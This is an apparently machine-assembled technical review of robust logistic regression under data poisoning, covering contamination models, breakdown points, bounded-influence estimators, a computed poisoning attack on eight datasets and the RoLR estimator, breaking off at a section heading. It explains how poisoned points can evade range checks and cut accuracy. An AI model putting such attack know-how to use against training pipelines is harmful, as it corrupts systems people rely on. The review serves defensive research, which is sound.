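# Robust logistic regression under data poisoning: guarantees, assumptions about the clean data, and the unknown poisoning level

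## Logistic regression, poisoned data and what a robustness guarantee says

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. A hospital might use it to predict whether a tumour is malignant from measurements of its cells, or a mail provider to predict whether a message is spam from how often certain words appear. The method multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. It learns the weights from past cases with recorded outcomes.

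Data poisoning means tampering with those past cases so that the method learns the wrong weights. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) divide such attacks by purpose. An indiscriminate attack raises the error on inputs in general, a targeted attack makes the model misjudge particular inputs, and a backdoor attack plants a pattern that later triggers an answer the attacker has chosen. A fitted logistic regression consists entirely of its weights, so an estimator that keeps them close to their right values limits all three kinds of attack. Robust logistic regression is the search for such estimators, together with proofs of how close the weights stay to those values when an attacker controls a given fraction of the data.

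### The model and its fit

Write x for the vector of features (statisticians also say covariates) of one data point and y for its label, which is 0 or 1. The logistic model supposes that there is a true parameter β*, a vector with one weight per feature, such that

P(y = 1 given x) = σ(β*·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The weighted sum β*·x is the log-odds of a yes, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 mean about 88%. Setting the first feature to 1 for every point gives the model an intercept, a weight that adds the same amount to each point's log-odds.

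Given n points, the log-likelihood of a candidate β is

ℓ(β) = Σ [ yᵢ log σ(β·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(β·xᵢ)) ],

the logarithm of the probability that β assigns to the labels that actually occurred. Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes this largest, or, what comes to the same, the β that makes the logistic loss −ℓ(β) smallest. The loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The one way it can go wrong on clean data is that some plane separates all the ones from all the zeros. The weights then grow without limit, and for this reason among others many users add a ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared length of β.

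How much does a single point matter to the fit? A point with label 1 contributes a loss of log(1 + e^(−β·x)), whose derivative with respect to β is −(1 − σ(β·x))x. A point with label 0 contributes log(1 + e^(β·x)), with derivative σ(β·x)x. One formula covers both cases:

gradient of one point = (σ(β·x) − y) x.

At the maximum likelihood estimate these vectors sum to zero. Each point pulls on the weights, and the fit settles where the pulls cancel.

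### What one bad point can do

The bracket in that formula always lies between −1 and 1. If an adversary changes a label from 1 to 0 and leaves the features alone, the gradient of the point changes by exactly x. In linear regression, by contrast, a single sufficiently extreme response can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) makes the same point using the influence function, which measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data is placed at a chosen point. Because labels can only be 0 or 1, the influence of a wrong label is bounded even for plain maximum likelihood.

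The features have no such limit. Suppose a model with one feature and no intercept has a positive slope on clean data, and an adversary adds a single point with a large positive feature value L and the wrong label, 0. At the new fitted slope β̂, this point contributes σ(β̂L)·L to the gradient, and the clean points' contributions must cancel it. Those contributions total at most S, the sum of |xᵢ| over the clean points, so σ(β̂L) is at most S/L. If L exceeds 2S, σ(β̂L) is below one half and β̂ is negative. A single point can therefore reverse the sign of the slope, and a larger clean sample doesn't prevent this because the adversary can choose a larger L.

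As L increases further, β̂ moves back towards zero from below, at a rate of roughly log(L)/L, because a very slight negative slope is enough to fit the bad point well. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls this implosion breakdown, and illustrates it by adding first 5 and then 10 outliers to the cases with label 0, which shrinks the fitted slope towards zero. The failure is easy to miss because the fitted weights are modest and look plausible.

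A single point can also distort the fit without any adversary. Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, refit a dataset of 33 leukemia patients, where the label records survival beyond 52 weeks and one feature is the white blood cell count. Leaving out one patient, number 15, multiplies the maximum likelihood weight on the cell count by about seven and moves the intercept from −1.31 to 0.21. One point in 33 is a poisoning level of 3%.

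A point has leverage when its features lie far from the rest. Leverage does damage only when combined with a wrong label. If a distant point has the label the model expects there, the factor (σ(β·x) − y) shrinks towards zero much faster than x grows, so the point's pull on the fit vanishes. The influence curves in the 2016 work on Wald-type tests show this effect, falling to zero on the side where the label agrees with the model. A defence that discards every distant point therefore throws away good data along with the bad.

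### What the adversary may change

A robustness guarantee requires a precise definition of what the adversary can do. The poisoning level, ε, is the fraction of all training points that the adversary controls, and the clean data are the points it has not touched. Three models of the adversary's powers are common.

In Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each training point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε. The adversary may know everything about the learning algorithm when it chooses Q, but it must choose before the data are drawn. It can add bad points but cannot remove good ones.

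Strong contamination gives it more. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, lecture notes from MIT, set out the procedure in order:

1. Nature draws n clean points.
2. An adversary with unlimited computing power sees all of them and knows which algorithm the learner will run.
3. It replaces any εn of them with whatever it likes.
4. The learner receives the result, with no marks on it.

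An adversary that replaces data points also deletes the originals, and in logistic regression the deletions can do more harm than the insertions. If 3% of borrowers default and the adversary can replace any 5% of the records, it can remove every default and still replace another 2% of the records.

Strong contamination goes by several names. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) notes that learning theorists call it "nasty noise", and *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) calls it bounded contamination. Hopkins and colleagues give "Huber contamination" as another name for it, which is imprecise because most of the literature, including *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), distinguishes the two.

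Results differ on whether seeing the sample helps the adversary. An oblivious adversary must commit in advance to a corrupted distribution, which can be any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two. The 2024 work proves this adversary equivalent to the strong one. Hopkins and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that the equivalence holds for many tasks but requires a polynomially larger sample. For deciding between two known distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that both adversaries make the task need comparable sample sizes after a slight rescaling of ε, while the 2023 work on mean testing finds sharp separations. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how many samples a task needs, and much less about what error is achievable.

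The oblivious version also applies when there is no attacker. An estimator that withstands strong contamination also works, up to constants, when honest data come from a distribution within ε of a logistic model. Statisticians who doubt that any real dataset is exactly logistic may care more about this case than about poisoning.

In the third model, label-only corruption, the adversary may change labels but not features. This model fits cases where the features come from a trusted system and the labels from people. In preference learning, for example, a model learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better, and the probability of each judgement is a logistic function of the difference between the answers. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reduces this problem to logistic regression with corrupted labels. By the gradient formula,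 the size of the largest features already in the data limits how much each corrupted label can change the gradient.

### Measuring the damage

Papers in this field report at least three different errors, and a good bound on one need not give a good bound on another.

Parameter error is the Euclidean distance between the estimate β̂ and the true β*. Direction error depends only on where the two vectors point, and can be measured, for instance, by the distance between them after rescaling both to length 1. Prediction error is the probability that the fitted model mislabels a new clean point.

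Suppose an estimator returns exactly half of β*. The estimate has the same direction as β* and predicts the same labels, because a yes-or-no prediction depends only on whether β·x is positive. But the parameter error is half the length of β*, and the probabilities are off. For example, a case whose true log-odds are 2 has an 88% chance of a yes, but the fitted model gives it 73%. These errors hardly matter for sorting mail, but they matter a great deal for setting an insurance premium or reading a weight as the effect of a treatment.

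The best possible result also depends on how error is measured. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* studies prediction error when clean labels follow a fixed rule, and the optimum in that setting is the poisoning level plus an arbitrarily small learning tolerance. In a logistic model, even clean labels are random, so predictions made with the true parameter are sometimes wrong, and a prediction guarantee has to bound the error beyond those mistakes. The goal in the 2025 work on preference learning is to keep parameter error small.

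Statistics has an older, coarser measure of robustness, the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace it to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. Its finite-sample version is the smallest fraction of the data points that, if altered, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the average of n numbers it is 1/n, because changing one number is enough, and for the median it is about one half.

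For logistic regression, the useful definition of the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad points that can make an estimate useless, either by sending it to infinity or by pinning it near zero. If only estimates sent to infinity count, an "estimator" that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, as Davies and Gather point out. Ridge-penalised logistic regression also has a breakdown point of 1 under that narrower definition. Its penalised loss at β = 0 is n log 2 whatever the data, so the minimum is at most n log 2, and the squared length of β̂ is at most n log 2 divided by the penalty weight. Poisoned data can still push the estimate towards zero, as the single-point calculation showed for the unpenalised fit.

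### Why some error always remains

Modern guarantees are finer than a breakdown point. A typical one says that for every β* in some class, and for every strategy of an adversary with poisoning level ε, the estimator satisfies with high probability

‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ C (√(d/n) + ε),

where d is the number of features and C a constant. The first term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. The second does not shrink. In linear regression with normally distributed features this form, multiplied by the noise level, is the best that any estimator can achieve under Huber contamination, as Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, recount. Proofs often leave C unspecified, so what they deliver is a rate and seldom a number that an auditor could use.

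A logistic regression with only an intercept shows why the second term is there. The data are a column of ones and zeros, and the model estimates only the log-odds of a one. Suppose that 55% of the recorded labels are ones, and that an adversary may have altered 5% of the labels. The true share of ones could be 50%, if the adversary changed zeros to ones, or 60%, if it changed ones to zeros, and the recorded data would be the same in both cases.

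The true log-odds are 0 in the first case and log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in the second. Every estimator gets the same file in both cases and must return the same answer, so it errs by about 0.2 or more in at least one of them. More data of the same kind would reduce only the error from chance. The ordinary standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 with 100 labels, similar to the error from poisoning, and 0.002 with a million.

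A Huber adversary with the same 5% does about half as much damage, because it cannot remove clean data. True shares of 50% and 55.3% ones can both appear as 52.5% in the poisoned data, and the unavoidable error falls to about 0.11. The problem is worse when outcomes are rare. If the file shows 5% ones and the adversary may have altered 5% of the labels, the true share could be anything from 0 to 10%, so the log-odds have no lower limit. Guarantees on parameter error generally have to restrict the clean data to exclude such cases.

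*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the general principle. Under Huber contamination, no procedure can distinguish two clean distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The unavoidable error is then the larger of the error from sampling alone and the modulus of continuity, which is the greatest distance between two parameters whose distributions are that close. The modulus is of order ε in well-behaved problems and can be much worse in others. Every guarantee requires ε below one half for the same reason, since an adversary who controls half the sample can make data from either of two parameters look like an even mixture of both.

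Label-only corruption is an apparent exception. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that in linear regression with clean, normally distributed features, the error can go to zero as data accumulate, even when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the responses. Their estimator relies mainly on points with very large features, where the signal is so strong that a corrupted response matters less. It requires an infeasible search, and they give evidence that no fast algorithm can match it. The result also depends on the adversary corrupting the same fraction of responses at every feature value. If the adversary can concentrate its corruptions at chosen feature values, so that ε is only the average fraction, the error is again of order ε.

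This does not carry over to logistic regression, at least for estimating the size of the weights. Suppose there is one feature, and the true slope is either 1 or 1.26. The curves σ(x) and σ(1.26x) are equal at x = 0, nearly equal for large |x|, where both are close to 0 or 1, and never more than 0.052 apart. An adversary who corrupts 5% of the labels at each value of x can hide a difference of up to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526, and so can make the two cases look identical. Any estimator then errs by at least 0.13 in one of them. Points with large features don't help distinguish the slopes, because their labels are nearly certain under either one. They can help estimate the direction of the weights, since two models with different directions predict opposite labels for some of these points.

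### An attack on the ordinary fit

The discussion so far concerns the worst case, and attacks on real data might do less damage. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (November 2026) tested how much damage a computed attack does on eight standard datasets in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. They attacked ordinary logistic regression with a ridge penalty of weight 1 and no method for detecting or resisting poison, so their results show the damage to an undefended model, not how well any robust method works.

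For each dataset they trained on 30% of the observations and tested on the rest, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker knew the clean training data and could add points but not remove any. It fixed the labels of its points in advance, alternating between 0 and 1, and chose only their features, which could lie anywhere in the same range. It chose them to maximise the logistic loss, on the clean training data, of the model fitted to the poisoned data. A local optimiser searched for these features from five random starts. The attacker's budgets were 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the clean training set, which correspond to poisoning levels ε of 4.8, 9.1, 13.0 and 16.7%. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy over five random partitions of each dataset, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1.

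| Dataset | 5% budget | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (counterfeit notes) | 0.132 | 0.176 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| Spambase (spam) | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.267 |
| College (type of university) | 0.144 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Biopsy (breast tumours) | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.099 |
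| OJ (brand of juice) | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Smarket (stock index) | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. Biopsy loses about one percentage point at the smallest poisoning budget and ten at the largest, while Banknote loses 13 and 29. Spambase loses 26 points at the smallest budget and little more as the budget grows. Smarket loses almost nothing, but only because the model trained on clean data was right 51% of the time and so had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

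The choice of error measure matters for the plateau on Spambase. The attacker was maximising the clean training loss, which rose from about 908 at the smallest budget to 998 at the largest. The fitted probabilities kept getting worse, but the yes-or-no predictions could not get much worse because their correlation with the true labels was already close to zero from the 10% budget upwards.

These attacks stayed inside the normal range of every feature, so a check for out-of-range values would have caught none of them. Costa and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained from unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. They also offer other explanations for the differences between datasets, such as how confidently the clean model classified its points, but they tested none of these explanations. Stronger attacks may exist, because the optimiser finds good attacks without proving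 them optimal. When the same team ran a global solver for an hour per case, it did not prove any of its results optimal either. On Biopsy at the 5% budget, the best upper bound on the attacker's objective was still 62% above the best attack found. Computing the attacks took under a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds.

Ridge-penalised regression keeps its coefficients bounded, but it still lost a quarter of its accuracy on Spambase to a poisoning level under 5%. Whether a robust estimator would have done better depends on three terms of its guarantee. The first is whether the adversary may change only labels, or may also change features or delete good points. The second is what the clean data must look like. For the simpler task of estimating a mean, Hopkins and colleagues give an error of order ε at poisoning level ε when the clean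 data are normal, but of order √ε when only their covariance is bounded. At ε = 1%, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The third is what the user must know. Many of these algorithms need the poisoning level as an input, and an attacker has no reason to disclose it.

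## Weighted and bounded-loss estimators from classical statistics

Statisticians began developing robust versions of logistic regression in the early 1980s. These estimators can be used without specifying a poisoning level.

### Why maximum likelihood collapses to zero

The single-point calculation in the previous section left out the intercept. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, settled the general case for an adversary who adds points to a clean sample in which no plane separates the points labeled one from those labeled zero. The adversary cannot drive the fitted weights to infinity but can drive all the slopes to zero, and 2d added points are always enough, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, 20 points are enough however large the clean sample is.

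The proof uses the fact that the best fit to N points has a total loss of at most N log 2, the bound already used for the ridge penalty, so no single point can have a loss above N log 2. For each feature, the adversary adds two points at the same distant position with opposite labels. Any fit that confidently predicts either label at that position has a large loss on one of the two points.

Suppose the data have one feature and 100 clean points with values between −3 and 3, and the adversary adds two points at x = 10,000, labelled 0 and 1. The loss budget is 102 log 2, or about 70.7. The fitted log-odds at x = 10,000 must lie between −70.7 and 70.7, because otherwise the loss on one of the two added points would exceed the budget by itself. Both labels also occur among the clean points, so the log-odds there cannot all be above 70.7 or all below −70.7. Because the log-odds are linear in x,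 they can rise or fall by at most 141.4 over a distance of at least 9,997. The fitted slope must therefore lie between −0.0142 and 0.0142, whatever the true slope is.

Fewer than 2d points are often enough. Croux and colleagues added one point to a classic dataset of 39 observations, which relates the constriction of blood vessels in the skin to the volume and rate of a breath. As they moved the point further out on the wrong side, both slopes went to zero and the share of correctly classified observations fell to nearly 50%. The standard errors do not reveal the problem, because they stay bounded as the slopes go to zero.

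An adversary can also replace points. According to Croux and colleagues, Christmann showed in 1994 that every sensible estimator goes to infinity once the adversary has replaced as many points as lie in the overlap between the two labels. This number depends only on the data, so choosing a different estimator doesn't help.

### Tapering the loss

An obvious repair is to stop any one point from running up such a large loss. Daryl Pregibon's estimator of 1982, in the form that Feng, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, give for it, replaces each point's logistic loss t by

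ρ(t) = t if t ≤ c, and 2√(ct) − c if t > c,

where the user picks the constant c. Beyond c, the point's pull on the weights shrinks by a factor of √(c/t). With c = 1, a point with a loss of 100 keeps a tenth of its pull.

High-leverage points still defeat this estimator. At a slope of β, a wrongly labelled point at a large distance L has a loss of about βL and an ordinary pull of about L. Tapering reduces the pull to about √(cL/β), which still grows without limit. The budget argument also still applies, because the tapered loss is unbounded and the adversary only has to move its points further out.

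A second flaw is that the tapered estimator is overconfident even on clean data, because it discounts unlikely labels that a logistic model produces at a definite rate. Suppose the model has only an intercept and 90% of the clean labels are ones. With c = 1, the fitted probability converges to about 94% instead of 90% as the sample grows. The estimator is therefore not Fisher-consistent, meaning that it does not return the true parameter when applied to the entire clean distribution. The later estimators all include a correction for this bias.

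### Limiting each point's pull

Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll (1989), in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, put a limit on the pull itself. Write p for the fitted probability σ(β·x), and s(x) = √(xᵀB⁻¹x) for the size of a feature vector relative to a matrix B, which the procedure estimates along with the weights. With r = y − p − c(x), they set the sum over all points of

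r · min(1, b/(|r| s(x))) · x

to zero. Measured on the scale of B, no term is larger than b. The number c(x) is the correction, and it makes the average term at each x zero when the model is true.

This requirement is very restrictive for a yes-or-no label, because the average over two labels can be zero only if their multipliers stay in the ratio of 1 − p to −p. Suppose p = 0.9 at some x, and the limit allows x a multiplier of at most 0.3 in size. Maximum likelihood multiplies x by 0.1 if the label is 1 and by −0.9 if it is 0. The corrected estimator uses a third of each, 0.033 and −0.3. Any estimator that meets the requirement is therefore maximum likelihood with a weight W on each point. W can depend on the features and the fitted probability but not on the label, so a wrong label gets the same weight as a right one at the same x.

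Ana Bianco and Víctor Yohai returned to Pregibon's approach in 1996 and gave the loss a ceiling. In the notation of Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, their estimator minimises

Σ [ρ(tᵢ) + G(pᵢ) + G(1 − pᵢ)], where G(u) = ∫₀ᵘ ρ′(−log v) dv.

Here tᵢ is again the logistic loss of a point, ρ is a bounded function and the two G terms are the correction. The budget argument no longer works, because a very badly fitted point adds only a bounded amount to the objective, so the fit can ignore it. The resulting weight is W = (1 − p)ρ′(−log p) + pρ′(−log(1 − p)).

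*Unified Robust Estimation* (2020) points out that in some applications the minimum does not exist. In *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, Croux and Haesbroeck (2003) found a function ρ for which the estimator exists exactly when the maximum likelihood estimate does. The slope of this ρ is constant at e^(−√c) for losses t up to c, then falls as e^(−√t).

Cantoni and Ronchetti (2001), in *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Models*, cap the Pearson residual r = (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which measures the surprise in a label in standard deviations. Their estimator solves

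Σ [ψ(rᵢ) w(xᵢ) √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) xᵢ − a(β)] = 0,

where ψ cuts r off at −c and c, w(x) is an optional weight against leverage, and a(β) is the correction. With no cut-off and w(x) = 1, the equation gives maximum likelihood again. The method also covers counts and other kinds of outcome, and it comes with matching tests for choosing which features to keep.

The table shows the weight W from these formulas, without any extra leverage weight, relative to the weight of a point with a fitted probability of 50%.

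| Fitted probability | Maximum likelihood | Bianco–Yohai with the 2003 loss, c = 0.5 | Cantoni–Ronchetti, c = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.014 |

### Why leverage needs its own weight

If a distant point lies where the model is confident, W falls faster than the distance grows, so the point's influence shrinks toward zero. But with two or more features, the log-odds stay constant in some directions. A point can lie very far out in such a direction, have a fitted probability of one half, and keep its full weight. The influence function of the unweighted Bianco–Yohai estimator is therefore unbounded. Croux and Haesbroeck fixed this by multiplying each term by a weight w(x) that falls with the distance of x from the centre of the features.

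Outliers distort the ordinary mean and covariance, so that distance is usually measured with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) instead. The MCD computes the centre and spread from only the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Croux and colleagues set h to about three quarters of the sample, drop every point whose distance exceeds the 97.5% quantile expected under normally distributed features, and fit the rest by ordinary maximum likelihood.

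Croux and colleagues tested the weighted estimator on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 points with two features and true slopes of 0.141. To each sample they added 11 points with a much wider spread and reversed labels, a poisoning level of 9.9%. The maximum likelihood slopes averaged about 0.02 and the weighted ones about 0.136. On clean data, the weighted estimator's mean squared error for each slope was nearly double that of maximum likelihood, though they call its errors "somewhat bigger".

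Weights that are easier to compute give less protection. Cantoni and Ronchetti suggest √(1 − h), where h is now a point's leverage score, the diagonal entry of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ for the feature matrix X. They warn that such weights do not have a high breakdown point. This is because if m points coincide, none of them can have a leverage score above 1/m. Ten poisoned points at the same place therefore each keep at least about 95% of their weight, however far out they are. The R function glmrob, which implements the estimator, gives every point equal weight by default, according to *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018).

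The leukemia data from the previous section show the difference on a real outlier. With patient 15 included, the unweighted Bianco–Yohai fit by Valdora and Yohai moves the cell-count coefficient about 60% of the way from the maximum likelihood value to the value without that patient. The version with leverage weights moves it 98% of the way.

### What the theory guarantees

On clean data, as the sample grows with the number of features fixed, the estimates converge to β* and their errors approach a normal distribution, which gives standard errors and confidence intervals. *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models* (2023) credits this result to Bianco and Yohai for the unweighted estimator and to Bianco and Martínez (2009) for the weighted one. With suitable leverage weights, the influence function is bounded.

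Bounded influence is much weaker than a guarantee against an adversary. The influence function is a rate of change at a poisoning level of zero, so it doesn't measure the damage when 5% of the data is poisoned. Cantoni and Ronchetti's guarantee for their tests assumes that the share of bad points is ε/√n, which shrinks as the sample size n grows. At ε = 0.04 and n = 10,000, this allows four bad points. None of these works proves a finite-sample bound on parameter error that holds against every strategy of an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data.

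Feng and colleagues, who propose their own estimator, RoLR, also criticize the earlier robust estimators because their breakdown points are, they write, generally inversely proportional to the number of features. They cite no proof, and the older literature doesn't contain an obvious one. Croux and colleagues described these breakdown points in 2002 as "not well established". Künsch and colleagues left the question open for variants of their estimator that ignore extreme points entirely. The general argument that Davies and Gather use to cap breakdown points in other problems gives no cap for logistic regression.

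The constant b limits a single point's influence on the estimate, measured in units of the estimate's own standard error. Künsch and colleagues show that b² cannot be smaller than k, the number of fitted weights, so the tightest possible limit grows as √k.

For Fisher-consistent estimators of this kind, the parameter error from poisoning can grow with √k, where k is the number of weights. On clean data, the average squared length of a point's influence equals n times the sum of the variances of the estimated weights. This quantity is at least as large as for maximum likelihood, where it is at least 4k if the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Some points therefore have an influence of about 2√k or more, and an adversary who places a small share ε of the data there moves the estimate by roughly 2ε√k. With 100 weights and ε = 1%, that is 0.2. An error bound of order ε would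 not grow with k.

### Choosing the constant

Users normally choose c or b to reach a target efficiency, which is the mean squared error of maximum likelihood divided by that of the robust estimator, both on clean data. At 95% efficiency, the robust estimator needs about 5% more clean data than maximum likelihood for the same precision. RobStatTM's *Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, an R function for the weighted version, takes a tuning constant, 0.5 by default, but doesn't take a poisoning level.

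The MCD and a rule from Cantoni and Ronchetti are partial exceptions. Using the MCD requires choosing what share of the points to rely on, and choosing three quarters means it can withstand at most 25% outliers. Cantoni and Ronchetti's rule starts from an assumed amount of contamination, ε. For a test of one weight, with ε = 0.04 and a tolerated error of 0.02 in the false-alarm rate, the rule limits the influence to about 10.4. They applied it to 24 measurements of insect damage to carrots and obtained c = 1.2.

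The choice of b can greatly change the estimates. On the blood-vessel data, Künsch and colleagues obtained slopes of 5.27 and 4.67 with b = 3.7√k, almost the same as maximum likelihood. Lowering b to 3.2√k raised them to 9.98 and 8.85. Two observations account for the jump, because without them a line almost separates the ones from the zeros. A robust estimator that downweights a few such points can therefore run into the separation problem even on unpoisoned data. Künsch and colleagues advise starting with a large b and lowering it in steps, while watching which points lose weight and how fast the standard errors change.

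Users who tune by efficiency don't have to guess what the attacker did, and they know in advance how much efficiency they will lose on clean data. They still don't know how large an error to expect at a given poisoning level. The estimators also do little to limit the influence of wrong labels on points with ordinary features. In a model with only an intercept, every point has the same W, so all the Fisher-consistent estimators above return the proportion of ones in the data, including the altered labels. The estimators are similarly weak against poisoned points with ordinary features near the decision boundary, where W is highest.

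### A comparison from 2026

In August 2026, Valdora and Yohai compared several of these estimators with a new one. The new estimator converts each label to a normal score, which is the normal quantile of (1 − p)/2 for a 0 and of 1 − p/2 for a 1, where p is the model's probability that the label is 1. At p = 0.99, the score is 0.01 for a 1 and −2.58 for a 0. The estimator then applies a bounded loss to the scores, with a correction for consistency.

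The simulation used 1,000 samples of 100 points with five independent normal features, two of which had a true weight of 2 and the rest 0. On clean data, the efficiencies relative to maximum likelihood were 93% for both weighted maximum likelihood and Bianco–Yohai, 87% for weighted Bianco–Yohai, and 111% for the new estimator (103% with leverage weights). An efficiency above 100% is possible because maximum likelihood is guaranteed to be the most precise only in large samples.

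They then added 10 points to each sample, a poisoning level of 9.1%. All 10 had the label 0 and every feature equal to z, for five values of z from 0.5 to 4.5. The older robust estimators had a slightly lower worst-case error across these values, but the new one did better when the outliers were extreme. An adversary who could spread out the points or mix their labels might do more damage to any of these estimators.

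Valdora and Yohai also give a lower bound on the breakdown point of their unweighted estimator, counting only estimates that go to infinity as breakdown. The bound looks wrong for logistic regression. It approaches one half when few labels are 0 and falls to zero when few labels are 1, but the estimator treats the two labels symmetrically and so must be equally fragile in both cases. Valdora and Yohai argue that a small fraction of outliers is enough to cause breakdown when few labels are 1. If the bound were correct, it would count against the claim by Feng and colleagues, because it does not depend on the number of features.

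Five features are few by modern standards, and leverage weights based on the MCD stop working once the features outnumber the h points it uses, because the covariance matrix of any h points then has determinant zero. Bianco and colleagues add penalties that set many coefficients to zero, but their theory assumes a fixed number of features. *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) tested enetLTS, a different robust method that combines such a penalty with trimming. The tests used 100 points with 100 and 200 features, ten of which mattered. enetLTS often had a larger error than the Lasso, a penalised logistic regression with no protection against outliers.

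## RoLR: filtering by size and maximising a trimmed correlation

The classical estimators have no bound on parameter error when an adversary controls a fixed share of the data. In 2014, Feng and colleagues published such a bound for an estimator they called RoLR, short for robust logistic regression, and believed it was the first for logistic regression with corrupted features. They concluded that RoLR gives a useful answer with up to 36% outliers. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, list the paper among earlier work on robust logistic regression. But its theorem fails on a simple example, in which outliers with norms no larger than those of ordinary data points make RoLR return a vector of zeros.

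### The estimator

In this literature, labels are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The product y(β·x) is then positive when β predicts a point's recorded label and negative when it predicts the other label.

RoLR builds on an estimator from Plan and Vershynin's *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012). In its simplest form, that estimator picks the β of length at most 1 that maximises the sum of y(β·x) over all points. The solution is the sum of the vectors yx, rescaled to length 1. The estimator does not use the logistic function, and Plan and Vershynin show that it works for almost any model in which the chance of a +1 depends on β*·x. But a single point with an enormous feature vector can dominate the sum.

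RoLR adds a filter and a trimming rule. The user supplies the training points and an upper bound n₁ on the number of outliers, which leaves n points presumed clean. (In this section n counts only those.) With d features, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the threshold T = 4√((log d + log n)/n).
2. Delete every point whose feature vector has length T or more.
3. For a candidate β, work out y(β·x) for each remaining point and add up the n smallest values.
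4. Return the β of length at most 1 for which this sum is largest.

RoLR adapts a trimming idea that Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) used for linear regression in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*. Their method drops the products that are largest in absolute value, whereas RoLR drops the largest signed products, which come from the points that agree best with β. Suppose n = 4 and the products for five points are 3, 1, 0.5, −0.2 and −40. The 2013 rule drops the −40, while RoLR drops the 3 and keeps the −40.

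RoLR recovers only the direction of the weights. Doubling β doubles every product, so the constraint sets the length of the estimate regardless of the data. Feng and colleagues assume that β* has length 1 and argue that this loses no generality because the features can be rescaled. But choosing the right scale requires knowing the length of β*. Without it, RoLR can make correct yes-or-no predictions but give the wrong probabilities.

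### The linear-programming form

Step 4 looks awkward, because the set of the n smallest values changes with β. For a fixed β, write zᵢ for yᵢ(β·xᵢ). The sum of the n smallest is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σ tᵢzᵢ subject to 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ tᵢ = n.

The sum is smallest when tᵢ = 1 for the n smallest values and 0 for the rest. For each fixed t the sum is linear in β, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so RoLR's search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. Trimming by absolute value does not have this property, which may be why Feng and colleagues changed the rule.

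What remains is a maximum over β of a minimum over t, and solvers prefer a single maximum. Take any number μ. Because Σ tᵢ = n,

Σ tᵢzᵢ = nμ − Σ tᵢ(μ − zᵢ) ≥ nμ − Σ max(μ − zᵢ, 0).

The two sides are equal when t picks out the n smallest values and μ is the nth smallest. The sum of the n smallest is therefore the largest value that the right-hand side can take as μ varies. Replacing each max(μ − zᵢ, 0) by a new variable ξᵢ gives the final form:

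maximise nμ − Σ ξᵢ over β, μ and ξ, subject to ξᵢ ≥ μ − yᵢ(β·xᵢ), ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖β‖ ≤ 1.

Everything is linear except the limit on the length of β, and standard solvers handle that too.

Feng and colleagues print a slightly different version, which does not work. They relax Σ tᵢ = n to Σ tᵢ ≤ n, which in the notation above means that μ cannot be positive. The objective then never exceeds zero, and β = 0 attains this maximum. It is the only solution unless some plane through the origin separates the two labels perfectly. Letting μ take either sign fixes the programme.

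### The theorem and the figure of 36%

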